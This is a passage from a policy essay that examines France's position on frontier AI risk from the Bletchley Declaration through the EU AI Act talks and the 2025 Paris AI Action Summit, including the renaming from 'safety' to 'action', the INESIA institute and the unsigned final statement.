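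This partly answers the point about the source of risk. The Act would cover a discriminatory recruitment tool whatever model it was built on. It would do less about a person who uses a model directly to cause harm. Mensch responded to that concern by comparing models to a programming language, in a comment Willison reposted, but Shrishak's example counts against Mensch's comparison. Mistral released a model in September 2023 without any moderation mechanism, and within days people showed that anyone could use it, with no application developer in between, to produce detailed instructions on ethnic cleansing.

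Le Grip's demand for proven risks is also hard to reconcile with the declaration, because a government that waits for proof would act only after the harm had occurred. The countries at Bletchley had said that the capabilities behind the risks were not fully understood and so were hard to predict. They added that the rapid and uncertain pace of change made it especially urgent to understand the risks and how to address them.

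Le Grip's speech was also awkward for the government because it publicly argued against two main features of the non-paper that appeared three days later. She explained that self-regulation could not have given companies legal security across the EU, and she wanted digital giants and start-ups to have different duties. In the non-paper, France proposed self-regulation for foundation models, with the same duties for all. Le Grip was a loyal member of the governing party, but she did not speak for ministers, and she was distinguishing companies by size, not models by power.

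France's third argument rests on the G7 code, which the three governments named as a possible basis for their own codes of conduct. Piquard (2023) had described the G7 approach in Le Monde as a middle way, non-binding like London's and general in scope like Brussels's. A baseline shared with other G7 countries arguably fits the cooperation on common principles that France had endorsed at Bletchley better than a law that only the EU would apply. But this argument mainly supports France's choice of instrument, which needed no further support. The three governments wrote only that codes "could" follow the G7 principles, and a developer could still refuse an outside evaluator under a voluntary code.

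The reply is weakest on testing. France could have said that it would evaluate models by other means, but in November 2023 it had no national centre for AI evaluation. It announced one in 2024. Even IRIS, which shared the French suspicion that the frontier agenda suited large American companies, wrote that regulation had to guarantee "the security of models".

Sayeedi also suggested, in France's favour, that the objections may have been the ordinary bargaining that precedes any EU deal. The outcome lends this some support, since France voted in February 2024 for a law with two tiers and compulsory adversarial testing of the most powerful models. Any contradiction was therefore in a negotiating position that France held for less than three months. However, Macron's complaints after the deal suggest that his objections were sincere.

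### The other endorsers and the next host

If France contradicted the declaration, so did Germany and Italy, which had also endorsed it, taken part in the testing session and signed the non-paper. The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe could reach "the top AI league worldwide" only if its rules covered applications and not the underlying technology, according to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*. Like Barrot's, his argument was economic and doesn't show that the models are safe.

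The EU had also endorsed the declaration, as had Spain, which drafted the tiered rules that France rejected. Governments on both sides of the AI Act dispute could therefore cite the same document, which is probably the best evidence that it did not settle the question.

Only France had promised to host the next in-person summit. No published text made the offer conditional on France's position in EU negotiations. But the French Presidency had mentioned the risks of frontier models when it accepted the role, and a host has a large say over the agenda, so other countries had more reason to ask how seriously France took those risks.

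*Introduction to French AI Policy*, a 2024 post by someone who had been working with the French government on AI governance, reports that people at policy events wondered why the government seemed dismissive of the risks and what that would mean for the summit. The post attributes this attitude to a lack of prominent voices raising the alarm in France. Mensch and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, both sceptical of catastrophic risks, sat on the committee that advised the government. The writer thought that hardly anyone had put safety arguments to ministers, not that ministers were closed to them.

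Pouget thought France could use the summit to promote openness and innovation, which many countries would welcome. But it would have to offer its own plan for dealing with AI's risks and convince others that it was not simply protecting its own companies. He warned that trying to "renege on previous areas of agreement" would antagonise allies. After the AI Act deal, Germany and Italy could leave frontier risk alone, but France, as host, had to decide how much of the next summit to spend on it.

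## How the hosting pledge became the Paris summit of February 2025

In March 2024, Macron asked the engineer Anne Bouverot to organise the summit that France had promised to host. Journalists were still calling it a "safety summit", for instance in a report on Modern Ghana. According to that report, her task was to continue international work towards "an open and democratic global governance of AI", which has more to do with who governs AI than with the risks of frontier models.

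Bouverot earned a doctorate in AI in the early 1990s and later ran the GSMA, the association of mobile phone operators. When Macron appointed her, she and the economist Philippe Aghion were co-chairing the commission advising the government on AI.

### The commission's view of extreme risks

The fifteen-member French AI Commission delivered its report, *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), to Macron that same month. Most of the report concerns the economy. It calls for €5 billion of public money a year over five years and warns that France and Europe are falling behind.

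The commission titled its first chapter "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". It said people should not be afraid of AI but should be vigilant. It sorted the risks into three groups: imperfections such as bias and invented answers, malicious use, and systemic risks such as the concentration of power in a few companies. It thought generative AI did not seem to make chemical or biological weapons any easier to produce than an online search did. Four months earlier, France had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out biotechnology as a field of particular concern.

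The commission called existential threats "still hypothetical" and said they might never materialise, so they could not be "the alpha and omega of our approach". But it concluded that France needed the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks. It also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

Pouget wrote that the commission "largely dismisses the risks as hype". He was right about the tone, but he did not mention these two proposals, which go further than anything the countries at Bletchley had agreed to. He also noticed the report's recurring suspicion that talk of extreme risk helps dominant American companies by raising barriers to entry. The United States had ordered its computing providers to report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as a way to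 slow foreign rivals and spy on them.

Bouverot and Aghion presented their work to members of parliament on 26 March, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Bouverot picked out seven of the commission's 25 recommendations. The seventh was a diplomatic initiative for the global governance of AI, and she said hosting "the next world AI summit" could be an opportunity to promote it. None of the seven dealt with the safety of frontier models.

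### Seoul and the choice of date

At the interim summit in South Korea in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral, signed voluntary commitments on managing the risks of their most powerful models. According to Neuillé's *From Safety To Action* (2025), Japan, South Korea and Canada launched AI safety institutes. Pouget noted that the Koreans had already dropped "safety" from the summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core pillars, so France was not the first host to widen the agenda.

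By July 2024, France had set the summit for 10 and 11 February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley instead of the year Britain had announced. Bouverot discussed the date that month on the Washington AI Network's podcast (2024) but gave no reason for it. She also gave no reason when she spoke to deputies on 5 February 2025. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Table ronde, ouverte à la presse, sur le sommet de Paris* (2025), she said only that Macron had decided more than a year earlier, following Bletchley, to hold the summit.

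The three extra months mattered a great deal. A summit in November 2024 would have taken place while Joe Biden was still president, and his administration had supported the British agenda. By February 2025 Donald Trump had taken office and rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety. France could not have foreseen this when it chose the date. Bouverot said in July 2024 that nobody knew how the American election would turn out.

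### From "Safety" to "Action"

Bouverot gave two reasons for the new name. She said safety "has a tendency to focus on the risks" and so keeps people from being "on the front foot". She also said France, as host of the third summit in the series, wanted to show people that governments were "not just meeting to meet".

The second reason need not have pushed safety aside. Bouverot thought governments should stop collecting "incremental voluntary commitments" and take stock of those they already had. Her interviewer objected that "voluntary" basically means nobody is checking. Bouverot agreed this was a problem and proposed setting standards and publishing where each company stood against them. She also wanted most test results to be public, except those concerning national security. A summit that did all this would have continued Bletchley's work.

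The first reason was a change of direction. Bouverot asked what a summit about red-teaming or frontier models would mean "for citizens around the world", and said she would rather talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change. Shortly before the summit, she said there was currently no evidence that an AI system could escape human control, and described the mood of late 2023 as "a bit of a science fiction moment". The organisers left loss of control off the agenda, although the Bletchley Declaration had named it as a way AI could cause harm.

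The French state was not entirely consistent about this. Neuillé points out that in May 2024 France issued a joint declaration with China that addressed existential risks from AI.

### The programme

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes:

- public interest AI
- the future of work
- innovation and culture
- trust in AI
- global governance.

The summit covered safety under the heading "trust in AI". The ministry said the summit built on advances made at Bletchley and Seoul and had three objectives: wide access to safe and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and effective and inclusive global governance. More than 800 people from companies, universities, governments and non-governmental organisations had met in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024. A steering committee of about 30 countries and international institutions advised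 the organisers.

India co-chaired the summit. Neuillé saw this as a way to give emerging countries a larger role, which fits what Bouverot had said in July. She said people everywhere she went wanted to hear that countries in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia could take part in AI and would get help with computing power, data and training. She called this the main thing the summit should deliver.

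The summit closed a week of events that began with a scientific conference and a cultural weekend. On 10 February, almost 1,000 people from business, government and civil society met at the Grand Palais, and heads of state and government held their session the next day. A business day took place at Station F, a large start-up campus.

The scientific report that the countries at Bletchley had welcomed was ready in time for the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues published it in January 2025 as the *International AI Safety Report*, with the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Britain's initiative had produced the report it was meant to, but the summit was not built around it. A summit report from AI for Good, a UN platform, describes Bengio's work as "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". A former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested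 the report was "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read").

### Investment and new institutions

Macron closed the first day with an appeal to investors. In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he announced €109 billion of private investment in France, from French and foreign companies, much of it for data centres. He said this matched recent American announcements, relative to the size of the country. France had 35 sites ready and exported surplus nuclear electricity, so investors only had to "plug, baby, plug". He promised simpler rules and faster permits, modelled on the rebuilding of Notre-Dame. He left "smart regulation" to the leaders' talks the next day and did not mention the risks of frontier models.

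Clara Chappaz, the minister for AI, defended the results before the foreign affairs committee of the National Assembly on 18 March. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Clara Chappaz* (2025) records that the left-wing deputy Arnaud Le Gall told her that €109 billion with only a small role for the state was "not a strategy". He pointed out that the Emirati fund behind €50 billion of it had also invested in Stargate, the American data-centre project. Chappaz replied that France needed the computing power and should not dwell on who was paying for it. She also said the AI Act regulated uses and not the technology, as France had wanted, although the final law also sets requirements for models.

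The summit produced two new bodies. Current AI, a public-private foundation, started with €400 million to pay for open models and other public-interest projects. A coalition for sustainable AI would work with the UN and the EU on energy use and smaller models.

The foundation closely resembles the international fund proposed in the commission's report. Bouverot and her colleagues on the commission had proposed €500 million a year for the fund, and the chair of the foreign affairs committee said before the summit that the foundation was to have €2.5 billion over five years, which is the same annual amount. The summit did not create the other institution the commission had proposed, a World AI Organization with binding standards.

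### The statement and the two missing signatures

About sixty countries, including China, signed a final statement that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Neuillé had correctly predicted that it would be hard to get the United States and China to agree on shared principles again, as they had at Bletchley.

The United States and Britain had different reasons for not signing the summit statement. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Laetitia Saint-Paul, who chaired the March hearing, thought instead that the United States wanted to keep its lead at any cost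 and that Britain wanted to leave itself room to catch up.

Chappaz said Britain had been closely involved in the preparations and that France still hoped to win it over. But Britain, which had started the series and announced France as the next host, did not sign the French text, objecting in part that it gave too little attention to security.

### The policies that Bletchley had put off

At Bletchley, participants had agreed to revisit a set of "more ambitious policies" at the next summits, in Korea and France. The UK government listed eight in its chair's summary. These policies were suggestions and topics of debate, so France had at most accepted that the summits would discuss them.

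| Policy put off at Bletchley | What became of it in Paris |
|---|---|
| Legal force for voluntary commitments, and common safety standards | Bouverot favoured standards beforehand, but the summit made nothing binding |
| Proof that a model is safe before deployment | Not among the announced results |
| Government testing during training | Not among the announced results |
| Standards for how often a model may fail or surprise | Not among the announced results |
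| Safety tests where people use a model, and off-switches in critical infrastructure | Bouverot supported procedures for each industry, but the summit announced none |
| The risks and benefits of open-source models | Taken up, mostly as something to fund |
| Interference in elections | Side events on AI and democracy |
| Fair access to the benefits of AI, and protection from its harms | Central to the agenda |

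The organisers took up the policies that help people gain access to AI and largely left out those that would restrict developers. The second item on the list was the most demanding. Some participants at Bletchley had suggested that governments should in certain circumstances presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, and that the model should have to pass "gates" before release. Bouverot's comparison of AI testing with the testing of medicines might have led her to the same position, since regulators don't let companies sell a drug before it has passed its trials, but she used the comparison only to explain what a test is.

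### The companies' promises and the French institute

The commitments that companies made at Seoul came closest to such gates. Each company promised to publish a safety policy by the French summit, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their policies in the days around the summit, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one. Mistral, the only French signatory, missed the deadline.

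These promises were due at the summit France hosted, and France's leading AI company had not kept one of them. Bouverot had said in July that the summit should review existing commitments, but Chappaz mentioned no such review when she listed the results for deputies.

France did more about public testing, an area where the Institut Montaigne had found it was behind. On 3 February 2025, a week before the summit, the government announced INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security.

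INESIA brings together existing institutes, including Inria, the national computer science institute. Chappaz said the government chose this over creating another body because of the cost. The partners would assess the security and transparency of models, including for national security, check whether the models comply with the AI Act, and help the authorities that supervise the market. INESIA also joined the international network of AI safety institutes. The deputy Christelle D'Intorni asked what resources it would have, and whether it might end up as "a small observatory". Chappaz described its tasks but gave no budget or staff numbers.

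This counts as keeping the promise made at Bletchley, since participants had committed only to "plan" investment in public testing. But it came fifteen months later, and pooling existing institutes does not by itself give France more people who can test a frontier model.

### Critics and defenders

DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) described the emphasis on competition and economic growth as a significant change in AI policy, which had previously focused on safety. Neuillé feared that France's approach could dilute the progress of the earlier summits. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the downgrading of safety looked like an attempt to reassure companies that France would not over-regulate them.

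Chappaz rejected this, telling deputies that France had put security "at the heart" of the discussions even though it had not called the event a safety summit. Her claim is hard to accept, because safety came under one of five themes and the most prominent result was money for data centres.

Other defenders made a better case by arguing for breadth. Julien Nocetti, an adviser at the French foreign ministry speaking for himself, told deputies that governments had hardly discussed how AI affects poorer countries, where workers label the data from which companies in richer countries profit. He wanted AI governance to include people from very different backgrounds and to avoid the failings of internet governance, which critics often describe as participatory but not pluralist. In GZERO Media's *France's AI Action Summit maps a European vision for AI* (2025), Justin Vaïsse of the Paris Peace Forum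 praised France's role in shaping global AI governance and said that Europeans "certainly have a right to regulate".

France could cite Bletchley in support of a broader agenda. The British chair had recorded that participants wanted governments to tackle present harms with the same energy as frontier risks, and fairness was on the list of postponed topics. But participants had also said that work on one did not exclude work on the other. Bengio took a similar view before Paris. He fully supported the organisers' aim of spreading AI's benefits around the world, but thought losing control of AI would be so serious that governments should take precautions before scientists agreed on how likely it was. The summit week included about a hundred events, which gave France room for both.

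### New Delhi, Geneva and the G7

India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, so "safety" did not return to the name. Bouverot gave a keynote there on 20 February. According to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she said that holding the summit in the Global South sent the message that AI was a worldwide transformation and not the privilege of a few nations or corporations. She had made much the same argument for the Paris agenda in 2024. The following summit is planned for Geneva.

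France also held the G7 presidency in 2026. Chappaz had told deputies the year before that France would remain active in the Hiroshima process, which produced the G7 code of conduct.
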